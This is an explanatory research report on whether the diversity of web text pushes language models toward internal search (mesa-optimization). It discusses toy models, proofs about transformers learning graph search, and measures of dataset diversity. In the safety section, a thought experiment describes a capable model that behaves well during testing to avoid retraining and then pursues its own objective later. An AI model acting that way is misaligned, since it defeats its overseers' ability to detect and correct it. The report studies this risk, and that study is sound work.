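# Whether the diversity of web-scale pretraining pushes language models toward learned optimization

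## Learned optimization and how language models are trained

Learned optimization occurs when a machine-learning model, itself produced by an optimization procedure, performs optimization when it runs. Optimizing here means searching a range of options for one that scores well on some measure. Training a neural network is optimization in this sense. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, in many small steps that reduce its errors on the training examples. The trained network often just turns inputs into outputs, but it could also search, comparing possible moves, plans or sentences before choosing one.

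*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced the terms *base optimizer*, for the training procedure, and *mesa-optimizer*, for a trained model that itself optimizes. The paper takes "mesa" from Greek for "below", as the opposite of "meta". A mesa-optimizer is the whole network and the algorithm it runs, not a smaller agent inside it. The paper identifies varied training environments as one condition that might produce mesa-optimizers, because search can work out an answer for each new situation, while stored rules have to cover every situation in advance. Language models are a difficult case for this reasoning because their training text covers nearly everything people write about, yet they appear to rely on many narrow rules.

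### Search and stored rules

The original example of a mesa-optimizer is the human being. Evolution is a base optimizer because it selects organisms, roughly speaking, for how well they pass on their genes. Most organisms are not optimizers themselves. A plant that grows toward the light, for example, is following a rule that selection built into it. Humans have built-in rules too, but they also work things out. Astral Codex Ten's *Deceptively Aligned Mesa-Optimizers* (2022) gives the example of a person who opens the fridge and eats a slice of cheese. Evolution gave the person hunger, but the person worked out how to satisfy it. The same ability lets people do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as build computers. Hubinger and colleagues offer the comparison as an illustration and as some proof that mesa-optimization can happen, but they warn that it does not stand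 up to close scrutiny.

The plant's rule is a *heuristic*, a fixed rule that maps some feature of the input to an output without comparing options. A *policy* is any rule that gives an action for each situation. Every system that acts has a policy, whether its actions come from heuristics, search or both.

A few simple rules, such as "block any line where the opponent has two", are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly without search, so there is no pressure for training to produce anything more sophisticated. For mazes, training could store the solution to one maze as a list of turns, but the list grows with the maze and is useless in any other. A general path-finding routine stays short however large the maze is, and it also works on mazes that weren't in the training data. However, it needs more computation at run time, because it has to explore each new maze instead of reading off a stored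 answer.

On the memorized maze, though, the two systems make the same moves, so an observer could not tell them apart by watching. This is why Hubinger and colleagues define optimization by the algorithm a system runs, not by its results. Their example is a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle because a person optimized its design, although the cap itself runs no algorithm.

### What counts as an optimizer

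The field has no agreed exact definition of optimization. The Dovetail research group, in *Defining optimization*, lists finding one among its core problems and says people tend to feel they know an optimizer when they see it.

Hubinger and colleagues count a system as an optimizer if it internally searches through possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective function that the system explicitly represents. Abram Demski, in *Selection vs Control*, points out that this definition covers only selection and leaves out control, in which a system steers toward a target without laying out the alternatives and scoring them. A thermostat is a simple example, but Demski worries that the definition would also exclude much more powerful systems. Alex Flint, in *The ground of optimization*, instead treats optimization as a property of a whole physical system that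 includes both the thing doing the optimizing and the thing it changes, such as builders and the house they are building.

It is also doubtful that humans, who were supposed to be the standard example of learned optimization, pass the 2019 test, since nobody has found a part of the brain that stores an explicit objective function.

From here on, this report uses "optimizer" in the narrow sense but drops the requirement that the objective sit in one identifiable place. A model optimizes if it searches among options for one that scores well on some objective. This definition excludes thermostats and bottle caps. It also allows for degrees, because a network could compare options on one kind of input and rely on heuristics for everything else.

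### Why the difference matters for safety

In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, Evan Hubinger said that once a model searches, the criterion it uses to choose among its options becomes a kind of objective. The model selects heavily for whatever meets that criterion, so the criterion needs to be a good one. Developers choose the objective of the base optimizer, such as a score for correct answers, but they do not write the criterion inside the trained model. Training checks outputs, so any internal objective that yields good outputs on the training examples will pass.

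The standard toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. Its developers give it a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Rewarding it for reaching something red would give identical scores on those mazes, so the two objectives cannot be distinguished from the training data. In a maze with blue doors and a few red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to a door, or it might navigate just as skillfully to a red object. Hubinger and colleagues call a model that pursues the red object *pseudo-aligned*, meaning that its objective agrees with the intended one on the training data but not reliably elsewhere.

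A model doesn't need search to make this mistake. One with the stored rule "head for red" would make it too, so ruling out learned optimization would not rule out models that learn the wrong thing. Search makes a model more competent at pursuing the wrong thing. If a wall blocks the way to the red object, an agent following a stored rule may get stuck, while a searching agent looks for another route.

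Astral Codex Ten takes this further with a thought experiment about a strawberry-picking robot that has learned to throw strawberries at the brightest object nearby, which in training was always a shiny metal bucket. If the robot only has reflexes, it will throw strawberries at a streetlight when tested beside one at night, and its programmers can train the fault away. A sufficiently capable mesa-optimizer might work out that throwing at the streetlight during the test would lead to retraining, and so fill the bucket for now and throw at the streetlight later. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues held that existing systems produced no dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that the conditions that would produce them were very poorly understood.

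### How language models learn

A language model reads and writes text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. One run of the network from input to output is a *forward pass*. To write text, the model produces one token per forward pass, adds it to the input, and runs again.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers train the network to predict each token in a very large body of text from the tokens before it. The text comes mostly from the web and is often trillions of tokens long. Gradient descent minimizes the sum of −log *p*(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁), where *p* is the probability the model assigned to *x*ₜ, the token that came next. Suppose a training text contains "She boiled the kettle and made tea", and after "made" the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to "coffee" and 0.3 to "tea". The penalty for this token is −log 0.3, or about 1.2 with natural logarithms.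 If the model had assigned "tea" a probability of 0.9, the penalty would have been about 0.1.

Although the model favoured "coffee", its next prediction still starts from "She boiled the kettle and made tea", because training always supplies the true earlier text, never the model's own guesses. This technique, called *teacher forcing*, dates from the 1980s, and *Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) explains that it underlies the training of modern language models. Its large practical advantage is that the network can make its predictions for every position in a passage in parallel. But it also means that during pretraining a wrong guess lowers the model's score without affecting the text that later predictions start from, so the model never has to recover from its own mistakes. That changes only when people use the model to write, and each token it produces becomes part of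 what it reads.

In *reinforcement learning*, the main method of the second stage, the model generates its own training data instead of learning to copy a fixed text. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the general scheme. An agent takes an action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. When the agent is a language model, the model is the policy, the state is the text so far, and the actions are the tokens it writes. A reward may depend on a choice the model made many steps earlier.

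Developers first used this stage largely to make models pleasant and useful to talk to. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare answers, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and its scores serve as the reward. For mathematics and code, a simple checking program can provide the reward instead. The model attempts a problem several times, the program marks each attempt right or wrong, and training favours the attempts that did better than the rest.

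More recent training tasks involve tools and many steps. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes the now usual sequence: pretraining, fine-tuning on good examples, training on human preferences, and then reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. It also notes that some developers add reinforcement-learning stages for tool use. In such a stage, a model might run a program, read the error message, change a line and run it again, so what it reads at each step depends on what it did before. The stages are not completely distinct, though, since fine-tuning on examples is teacher-forced, as pretraining is.

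### Reading information and testing whether the model uses it

If behaviour cannot show whether a network is searching or using stored rules, researchers have to look inside it. During a forward pass, each layer computes a long list of numbers, its *activations*. A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from those numbers. To find out whether a chess-playing network keeps track of the opponent's king, a researcher could record its activations over thousands of positions, train a probe to predict the king's square, and test it on new positions. If the probe does well, the activations contain information about where the king is.

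Even if a probe can decode information from a network's activations, the network may not use it. Van Duijn and colleagues call this the causal gap. They also caution that a powerful enough probe may learn to compute the answer itself when the network has not.

*Activation patching* closes the gap by intervening. A researcher runs the model on a prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", to which it answers "Paris", and then on a changed prompt such as "The Colosseum is in". In a third run, again on the changed prompt, the researcher overwrites a single activation with its value from the first run and watches what happens to the probability of "Paris". The usual measure is the share of the lost probability that comes back:

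effect = (*P*patched − *P*changed) / (*P*original − *P*changed)

If "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 on the original prompt, 0.02 on the changed one and 0.68 after the patch, the patch restores 0.66 of the 0.88 that was lost, so the effect is 0.66 / 0.88 = 0.75. That one activation carries most of the information that made the difference, and the model uses it.

A small network trained on the board game Othello provides both kinds of evidence. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, its developers trained it only to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, and never showed it a board. Probes could nevertheless recover the state of the board from its activations. The probes were fairly complex, so they might have computed the board state themselves. But when the researchers edited the activations to encode a different board, the network began to predict moves that were legal on that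 board. This is hard to explain unless the network was using the board it had encoded. Later work found that simple linear probes were enough if they classified pieces as "mine" or "yours" instead of "black" or "white".

Still, a network can encode a board and use it without searching, for example by mapping the board directly to a move with heuristics. Evidence of search would have to show that the network represents several candidate moves or plans and chooses among them by how they score.

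### From a pressure in training to a result in the weights

Even if diverse tasks favour models that search, gradient descent may not produce such a model. Hubinger and colleagues discuss this problem as *reachability*. Gradient descent moves by small steps, each of which has to improve performance, at least roughly. A search procedure needs parts that propose options, predict where they lead, and score them. If half of such a procedure performs no better than none, training may never assemble the whole, while each additional heuristic improves performance a little as soon as it appears. Diversity could therefore create a real pressure toward search without training ever producing a model that searches. Finding search in a model would not show that diversity caused it either, because the search may have arisen for unrelated reasons.

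Hubinger and colleagues had mainly reinforcement learning in mind, though they allow that any sufficiently expressive learned system might in principle perform optimization. Language models might therefore learn to search, but this possibility doesn't show how strongly training them on prediction rewards search.

The argument for search depends on the *effective number of tasks*, which is the number of situations that need different policies. Variety of subject doesn't always match this number. Web text varies enormously in subject, language and style, and developers value that variety. The Pile, a well-known training collection, includes computer code, medical papers and philosophy. But the same few rules about how match reports are written may be enough to handle ten thousand reports of different football matches, while two maze puzzles that differ by a single wall may look almost identical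 on the page and have entirely different solutions.

The question therefore has two parts. One is whether web text contains enough situations of the second sort, and whether training on text prediction penalizes failure on them heavily enough, for search to lower the training loss more than additional heuristics would. The other is whether gradient descent has built search into the weights. Multi-step reinforcement learning with tools mainly affects the first part, because it changes both the tasks and what counts as success.

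## The argument that diverse environments favour learned search

Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization power in bits, where each bit halves the number of policies under consideration. If a task has 1,024 possible policies and 8 of them are good enough, narrowing the options to those 8 takes seven bits. Their first premise is that reaching a given standard of performance always takes some minimum number of bits.

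The second premise is that the bits can come either from gradient descent, which selects well-tuned heuristics during training, or from the trained model, which can search for a good action when it runs. In 2019 developers typically used far more computation to train a model than to run it, and Hubinger and colleagues thought this generally favoured doing the work in training. Go, chess and shogi were exceptions, because the best programs for those games combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search.

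The third premise is that a bit of optimization achieves more when a search applies it to the current situation than when training applies it in advance. Training must divide its optimization among all the situations that stored heuristics have to cover, while a search can apply all of its optimization to the one at hand. Search can also start immediately on a situation that never came up in training, whereas gradient descent can only correct the model afterwards. If situations are varied enough, a training run should therefore gain more from building one search procedure than from tuning a separate response to each situation.

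### The toy model

Hubinger and colleagues put these premises into a small formula. An environment has N instances, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits to spend, a quantity roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It spends f(x) of them on building a learned optimizer that supplies x bits every time the model runs, and it divides the remainder evenly among the instances. Each instance then gets (P − f(x))/N bits of stored tuning and x bits of search, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes the total largest:

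x* = arg max [(P − f(x))/N + x], subject to f(x) ≤ P

Only the first term is divided by N, because a bit of tuning helps just one instance, while a bit of search helps whichever instance comes up.

The paper leaves f unspecified. As an example, let P = 10,000 and f(x) = x², so that each further bit of search uses more of P than the last. One more bit then uses about 2x bits, so each instance loses 2x/N bits of tuning and gains one bit of search. Adding search helps until 2x/N reaches 1, so the best x is N/2, provided f(N/2) is no more than P.

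| Environment | Search per instance (x) | Stored tuning per instance | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 instances | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 instances | 50 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 1,000 instances | 100 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1,000 instances in 10 families | 5 | 997.5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 instances, at most 20 bits of search | 20 | 9.6 | 29.6 | 10 |

With 10 instances, search is hardly worth building, since it raises the total by only 0.25 per cent. With 100 instances, it raises the total by 25 per cent. With 1,000, the formula gives 500 bits of search, which would require 250,000 bits of training, so x stops at its ceiling of 100. Building search then uses the whole budget, but the total is still ten times what tuning alone could provide.

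Suppose the 1,000 instances fall into 10 families, and one policy works for every member of a family. Training then has to produce only 10 policies, so the effective number of tasks is 10 and the best x drops from 100 back to 5. The pressure toward search has almost disappeared, even though the model still encounters 1,000 different situations.

The last row adds a limit on run-time computation. Hubinger and colleagues note that x must have some maximum, because a model can do only a limited amount of computation when it runs. If one forward pass has room for 20 bits of search, the limit takes effect at 40 instances, and diversity beyond that worsens performance without adding more search. If the task needs 60 bits per instance, the model with 1,000 instances fails whether it searches or not.

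Hubinger and colleagues describe this as a toy model with many questionable assumptions, meant only to sketch a pressure toward mesa-optimization. One assumption is that bits of tuning and bits of search add together, although in the chess programs good heuristics make the search more effective. They still use the argument to suggest that developers might make mesa-optimizers less likely by training many narrow systems instead of one general one.

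### Different answers, one method

The size of N depends on how one divides an environment into instances, and Hubinger and colleagues admit that this makes the definition vague. For example, it is unclear whether N is larger for an environment with the same broad layout every time but completely random details, or for one with two very different kinds of instance and little variation within each kind. They suggest holding diversity fixed at every level but one and asking what happens as that level changes. This keeps the model usable as a thought experiment but doesn't provide a value of N for a real dataset, which is hard to obtain for text.

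Policies for real instances also partly overlap. Two chess positions may require different moves, but keeping the king safe helps in both, and every heuristic that carries over like this lowers the effective number of tasks.

A large N isn't sufficient either. A network trained on a million randomly labelled images would have to learn each label separately, because no label helps predict another and no amount of search at run time could work one out. Search helps when the answers differ from one instance to the next and a single method finds them all. Mazes have this property, and chess positions have it to a large degree. Hubinger and colleagues point out that one strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works across an enormous number of boards.

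The need for a common method also matters for the cost of search, f(x), which the toy model treats as independent of how varied the environment is. Hubinger and colleagues justify this by saying that optimization is a general algorithm that looks much the same everywhere. They concede that the cost will depend on N to some extent, but think the model holds as long as environments differ mainly in how much optimization they need, not in how hard optimization is to do.

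That condition is hard to meet. Every part of a search procedure requires knowledge of the problem. The same knowledge of walls and corridors applies to every maze, so adding a thousand mazes raises N but does not change f. If the thousand new instances include tax returns and chess endgames, training also has to build a way of predicting and scoring outcomes for each kind of problem.

In the extreme case, the cost of search grows in proportion to N. If f = x²N/10, for instance, N cancels out of the trade-off, and the best x is 5 whether there are 10 instances or 1,000. Diversity then adds no pressure toward search. Real environments presumably lie somewhere between this case and the original model. But much of the variety in web text is in the kind of problem, which is where the assumption of a constant cost is weakest.

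### How much search fits in a forward pass

Nearly all language models are *transformers*, networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. A transformer cannot repeat these layers when a problem is hard, so it can do only a limited amount of search before producing a token.

*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) proves such a limit for a task that involves following a chain of links. For any fixed depth, a transformer that answers immediately will, on some set of these problems, have an average reward at least a constant amount below the maximum. A one-layer transformer can solve the task if it writes out intermediate steps, which is one reason written reasoning matters so much to the question of learned search.

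A fixed limit can still be high. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied a simplified transformer that has to decide whether two points in a network of links are connected. They proved that L layers are enough whenever no two connected points are more than 3^L links apart, which means 9 links for two layers and 81 for four. If the weights are not negative, this limit is exact, because the model fails on some network where connected points are one link further apart. In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) proved that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look 1 + 2^(k−3) steps ahead before choosing where to go, so ten layers are enough for 129 steps.

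These problems suit transformers unusually well because the prompt lists every point and link, and the layers can extend all the paths at the same time. In chess, by contrast, a network would have to generate the positions that might follow from the current one, and their number multiplies with every move. The ceiling on x therefore varies with the problem, even for a single network. A network that can search a listed graph to great depth may be able to search only a little way in other problems.

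### Whether gradient descent finds search

In the toy model, training simply adopts the best x. Gradient descent may be unable to get there, which is the problem of reachability.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) tested whether training teaches transformers to search. They gave small transformers a list of one-way links between numbered points, a start and a goal, and trained them to output the next point on a path to the goal. They measured a problem's difficulty by its lookahead, roughly the number of steps a model must search to tell the right next point from a wrong one.

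The outcome depended on the training graphs. Randomly generated graphs rarely need a lookahead of more than one or two, and a six-layer model trained on 883 million of them did poorly at longer lookaheads, including some from its training data. A second model trained on the same number of graphs, but these were built so that every lookahead was equally common and shortcuts did not work. It was close to perfect on every test set. Since both models saw the same number of examples, the difference came from how often the examples required search.

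The researchers then disturbed individual connections between positions and patched activations to find out what the successful models were doing. For each point in the graph, the model keeps a set of the points reachable from it. Each layer merges these sets, so their reach can double from one layer to the next. This is search in only a weak sense, because although the network finds which points lead to the goal and outputs one of them, the objective comes from the prompt and the test is yes or no.

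Saparov and colleagues nevertheless concluded that standard training would not give future transformers a robust ability to search. As the graphs grew, the share of training runs that succeeded fell to nearly zero. Larger models did not learn the task more reliably, and letting models write out their search step by step did not solve the problem. They suggested that a curriculum of gradually harder problems might help.

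Research since then has explained much of this failure. Ye and colleagues showed how problems that are too hard can push training toward heuristics. Their two-layer transformers learned to predict connections almost perfectly on random graphs, then scored close to zero on a simple test with two separate chains. The models had learned to guess that two points are connected if both have many links. The proof shows that gradient descent strengthens the true algorithm and suppresses this guess on graphs within the model's capacity. It strengthens the guess on connected graphs beyond that capacity, because the algorithm cannot give the right answer there but the guess often can.

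When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs that were too large, standard transformers learned a solution that also worked on the chains. Keeping a small share of oversized graphs did no harm, but removing too many graphs did, because models that had seen only short distances failed to extend the method to longer ones. The toy model does not capture the harm from oversized graphs. In it, instances that need more search than the model can perform leave x at its maximum, whereas in these experiments they steered training away from search.

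Easy problems also matter. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) used star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length leave a central point. The model sees a target at the end of one branch and has to name the first point on that branch, without writing out intermediate steps. Nothing near the centre indicates the right branch, so the model has to trace the whole branch to do better than chance. They trained each model on branches of only one length, so a model gained nothing from tracing part of a branch.

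A small transformer trained from scratch learned to solve three-step problems but failed at four steps. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five steps. The newer GPT-5.4, which the researchers could not fine-tune, reached seven with examples in its prompt. These figures are the most steps at which each model performed detectably above chance, not necessarily reliably.

Language models trained on five-step problems could solve some problems of up to eight steps, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did better than guessing. Xu and colleagues use this gap between what models can do and what they can discover to reconcile their results with those of Saparov and colleagues, whose models handled much longer searches after training on easy and hard problems together. Each additional step needs only one more round of the same computation, so once a model can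 solve short problems, a small change in the weights lets it solve slightly longer ones. Gradient descent needs this gradual progression, which a mixture of difficulties provides.

In their tests, the language models already managed between three and five steps before any fine-tuning on the task and without examples in the prompt. Ordinary training, through some combination of pretraining and later training, had therefore given them a shallow form of this ability.

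The training objective also matters. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) compares next-token prediction with training a model to predict several tokens ahead. It identifies a circuit that plans by reasoning backwards, and proves that multi-token training produces this circuit in a simplified setting where next-token training cannot.

In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi gave computer-checked proofs that gradient descent can produce a complete search algorithm. The algorithm is depth-first search, which follows one path through a graph until it runs out of unvisited points, then backs up and tries another. Their two-layer transformer writes down each move. One part of its second layer favours unvisited points linked to the current one, and another gives a lower score to the point the search came from, so the network backs up only when no linked point is unvisited.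 Under idealized gradient descent with infinitely small steps, training drives the error toward zero on every graph of the size used in training, including those left out of training.

This proves that search can be learned, though under helpful conditions, since Ma and Sojoudi fixed the first layer and part of the second in advance and used a carefully chosen curriculum. They also observe that large trained models seem to rely on approximate search guided by heuristics, which their proof does not cover. The later results make it unlikely that the failures of 2024 came from a general inability of transformers to learn search. Gradient descent can find search when the data contains problems that shortcuts can't solve, includes easy versions of them, and mostly stays within what the network can compute. The diversity argument assumes a large N but none of these conditions.

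### Why one maze might be enough

Hubinger and colleagues have a second argument for learned search, which does not depend on diversity. Training methods tend to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure, such as the general path-finding routine for mazes, can be a very compact way of storing a complicated policy. They also suggest that predicting people who plan might itself lead a model to plan.

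If the training environment is a single maze with two ways to go at each junction, storing a route through 1,000 junctions takes 1,000 bits, and storing one through 5,000 takes 5,000. A general path-finding program that takes 2,000 bits would be longer than the first route but shorter than the second. In the second case, a training method that strongly favours short programs would produce a system that can solve any maze, although it had seen only one. The toy model does not predict this, since the best x in its worked example is half a bit at N = 1.

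The strength of this argument depends on where the preference for simplicity comes from and how strong it is. Hubinger and colleagues list as sources penalties on the size of the weights, designs that reuse weights, and a tendency of neural networks to fit simple functions even without such penalties. A small network's limited capacity also encourages compression. Making the network larger relaxes that pressure but widens the range of algorithms it could contain, so the net effect of size is unclear.

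Evolution was under pressure to build brains that could be specified with little information, a pressure that deep learning lacks. Evolution selects DNA, which specifies a brain's wiring only indirectly, whereas gradient descent sets each weight directly.

In Ma and Sojoudi's proof, the training data consist of a single small graph with its points relabelled in every possible way, and the resulting search works on all graphs of that size. This resembles the one-maze argument, but they had already built much of the network in a form that suits depth-first search. The proof is therefore weak evidence about whether an ordinary network would learn a short program rather than a long list of answers.

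### Penalties on run time

Search needs less storage but more computation, so a preference for fast programs should work against it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on run time to favour heuristics worked out during training over search by the trained model. They also offer a speculative conjecture that, among the logic circuits that solve a given problem, neither the one with the fewest gates nor the one with the fewest layers can be a mesa-optimizer.

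Paul Christiano raised the underlying question in *Open question* (2018), which also explains why a proof is hard to find. The natural approach would be to cut the unwanted optimizer out of a circuit and show that a smaller working circuit remains. But no efficient procedure can do that if the optimizer is thoroughly scrambled together with the rest of the circuit.

Evan Hubinger then argued, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), that enough diversity can overcome a penalty on computation. Hubinger considers tasks such as classifying an image according to a set of training data supplied with it. With only a few such tasks, the smallest circuit would probably be a table of stored answers. But the table grows with every task, while a learning algorithm stays about the same size. At some finite number of tasks, the table becomes larger than the algorithm, so the smallest circuit is one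 that learns, or searches, when it runs. The safety concern is that such a circuit might find a policy with a harmful objective, even though the circuit has no superfluous parts.

A critic replied in the comments that people use machine learning only because they cannot write down the direct solution. A direct solution would be faster, the critic argued, so a penalty on computation should remove search along with every other unnecessary step. A program could identify its task and run a ready-made policy for it. Hubinger answered that the number of gates matters as well as speed, so a giant lookup table would lose. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where it is hard to see how stored answers could beat gradient descent once there are enough functions. The critic accepted that a table would lose in such cases but still expected the fastest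 solution to combine very good heuristics.

The remaining disagreement is about how much structure tasks have. When a problem has regularities that a heuristic can exploit, the heuristic usually needs less computation than a search would. Some problems have almost no such regularities. Cryptographic hash functions, for instance, scramble their input so thoroughly that the only practical way to find an input with a given output is to try inputs one after another. Most of what people write about is probably much closer to the first kind of problem.

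*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) applies the same concern to real training. The compression argument works best when short programs have a large advantage and computation is unlimited. In modern deep learning, computation is fixed and the preference for short descriptions is not very strong. A network with billions of weights has ample room for the 5,000-bit route and gains little by replacing it with a 2,000-bit program. Avoiding search doesn't save time either, since every forward pass runs through the same layers. But any part of those layers used for search is unavailable for heuristics that might improve the network's predictions more. The post concludes that gradient descent is much less likely to produce search than people commonly believed, although it concedes that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent favours in realistic environments.

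## What counts as a task in web text and how its diversity is measured

The diversity argument needs a value for N, which Hubinger and colleagues admit depends on how one divides an environment into instances. An environment made of mazes can be divided into individual mazes, but web text has no such obvious divisions, and researchers who model it have used units of very different sizes.

Suppose 190 web pages each contain one sentence naming the capital of a different country, such as "The capital of France is Paris." At seven tokens per sentence, this text could be counted as 1,330 token positions, 190 documents, one task (naming capitals), or one operation applied to 190 objects. The number of tasks, N, could therefore be anywhere from 1 to 1,330, depending on the unit.

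### Tokens and documents

The token position is the unit that training uses, since the loss is a sum over positions. Almost every position in a long text follows a sequence of words that never occurred before, so this count runs into the trillions. But most positions don't need their own policy. On the pages about capitals, the same few rules predict "capital", "of" and "is" every time. Even a change of wording may make no difference to the policy. *Beyond Scale* (Miranda, Lee et al., 2023) gives the example of "The great paper" and "the fantastic paper", which mean nearly the same thing, although any measure that counts tokens treats them as unrelated. The number of positions is therefore a very loose upper limit on N.

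Documents are closer to what people mean when they call the web varied, but counting them can overstate or understate the number of tasks. Many documents can share a few policies, as the football reports do, while a single medical paper may need separate sets of rules for its citations, its argument and the arithmetic in its tables.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, worked with a smaller unit. A parallel structure is a pair of phrases in the same stretch of text that follow the same pattern, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "Infant mortality in 2013". To find such pairs, the researchers trained a language model on the earlier phrase for one step and measured how much this improved its prediction of the last token in the later phrase:

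strength = log *p*(*x* | *c*; *w*′) − log *p*(*x* | *c*; *w*)

Here *x* is the last token of the later phrase, *c* is the text before it, and *w* and *w*′ are the model's weights before and after the training step. In practice, each training step used a small batch of earlier phrases to save computation. A high value means that what the model learned from the earlier phrase carried over to the later one. This is close to what N requires, because it groups phrases by whether the same change in policy helps with both, regardless of their subject.

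These pairs matter a great deal for *in-context learning*, which is improvement at a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the weights. Chen and colleagues replaced the last token of the later phrase in the strongest pairs with a random token, then continued training GPT-2 models on the damaged text. They tested the models on nine simple tasks, such as changing the tense of a verb or copying words. Accuracy fell by 51 per cent relative to models that continued training on clean text, whereas damaging the same number of tokens at random reduced it by only 2 per cent. Ordinary text evidently contains many small tasks that repeat within a page or two, and models learn from them during training. But the method compares phrases only within one stretch of text, so it cannot measure how many different tasks the whole collection contains.

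### Hidden tasks and reusable parts

Another approach is to imagine a process that could have produced the text and count the tasks in that process. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) assumes a process that picks a task at random from a fixed collection, then generates text from that task's probability distribution. The text never names the task, so a model has to infer it. N is the size of the collection. Different tasks need different policies here because the theory requires their distributions to differ by at least a certain amount.

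The theory also requires every task to have some minimum probability. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the number of tasks must be finite. If no task is rarer than one in a million, for example, there can be at most a million tasks. Wies and colleagues need this assumption because a model could hardly recognize a task that almost never occurs. The assumption is doubtful for the web, where much of the text may belong to kinds too rare to meet any useful minimum.

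Given these and a few other assumptions, Wies and colleagues prove that a model trained on the mixture can perform any task in the collection after seeing a moderate number of examples in its prompt. The examples quickly rule out the wrong tasks, because the prompt's probability under a wrong task, relative to the right one, shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate. Part of the proof holds even if the answers in the examples are randomly flipped. They conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. A model could do this by storing a policy for every task and choosing among them, much like the program that the critic of Hubinger's circuit argument had in mind. It could therefore perform a large number of tasks without searching for a good answer to any of them.

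Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, object that such a collection has no internal structure, while language builds new things out of old parts. In their model, a tree of operations generates each document. An operation might supply the capital of a country, convert square metres into square feet, or repeat another operation for every item in a list. The tree's description length is the number of nodes it contains. With 100 operations to choose from at each step, there are 100³, or a million, possible three-step tasks.

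Their main theorem concerns an ideal predictor that knows the probability of every document. The predictor reads a series of examples of some function, such as countries followed by their capitals, and has to complete each one before seeing the answer. On average, its total number of mistakes over *n* examples is at most a constant times

*R*ₙ + *D*

where *D* is the description length of the function and *R*ₙ is the extra complexity of repeating an operation *n* times. The number of possible combinations does not appear in this bound. The number of objects, such as countries, doesn't appear either, though the constant depends on the grammar that generates the text. Hahn and Goyal also trained small transformers on text of this kind. In-context learning became harder when they added functions but not when they added objects, and the models could combine skills that had never occurred together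 in training.

Whether N is 100 or a million in this example depends on how the model works. N would be a million for a model that stored a separate rule for every combination, but a model that stored the parts would need only 100 rules and a way to work out which ones apply to a given text. This is probably the most favourable description of web text for the diversity argument, because there are too many combinations to store and a single method can handle them all. The theorem doesn't specify that method. A network might compare possible combinations and choose the best, or recognize each part directly from cues in the text.

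Each of the pages about capitals needs a different answer, but no search could derive "Paris" from the word "France". The model has to store the fact, just as a network has to store the labels of randomly labelled images. Much of the variety in web text is presumably of this kind, so it gives a model more to remember but no more reason to search.

### The diversity coefficient

Researchers have computed the diversity coefficient for the text used to train language models. Miranda, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Is Pre-Training Truly Better than Meta-Learning?*, describe it as intended to approximate the effective number of tasks in a dataset, which would make it an estimate of N.

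*Beyond Scale* applies it to text. The calculation starts with random batches of text from the collection and a copy of GPT-2, which serves as a fixed instrument for comparing them. For each batch, the researchers retrain only GPT-2's final layer to predict that batch's tokens. They then calculate how strongly the predictions depend on each weight in the network. For weight *w*ᵢ, this is the average value of

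(∂ log *p*(token) / ∂*w*ᵢ)²

which is large if a small change in the weight would change the predictions a lot. The result is a list with one number per weight, and it acts as a fingerprint of the batch. If two batches draw on the same parts of GPT-2, their fingerprints have a similar shape.

The coefficient is the average cosine distance between the fingerprints of two batches. Cosine distance compares the proportions in two lists and ignores their overall size. For a network with only three weights, the fingerprints (3, 4, 0) and (6, 8, 0) are at distance 0, because the second is double the first. The fingerprints (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 4) are both nonzero in only the first weight, and their distance is 1 − 9/25, or 0.64.

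| Text | Diversity coefficient |
|---|---|
| One token repeated almost without exception | 0.05 |
| Abstracts of medical papers (PubMed) | 0.168 |
| Hacker News discussions | 0.201 |
| Selected Wikipedia articles | 0.214 |
| C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages | 0.237 |
| The Pile | 0.246 |
| The web pages within The Pile | 0.250 |
| Tokens chosen uniformly at random | 0.404 |

Among the real collections, general web text scores higher on diversity than text on a single subject, which is sensible. Miranda and colleagues use the two artificial texts as reference points for low and high diversity, and conclude that language models train on highly diverse data.

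The reference points, however, are a serious problem for the diversity argument. The best policy for random tokens is to give every token in the vocabulary the same probability regardless of context, and the best policy for the almost constant text is to predict the same token every time. One trivial policy is enough for each collection, so N is 1 at both ends of the scale. The measure gives noise the highest score even though search cannot help a model predict noise, so it cannot be N.

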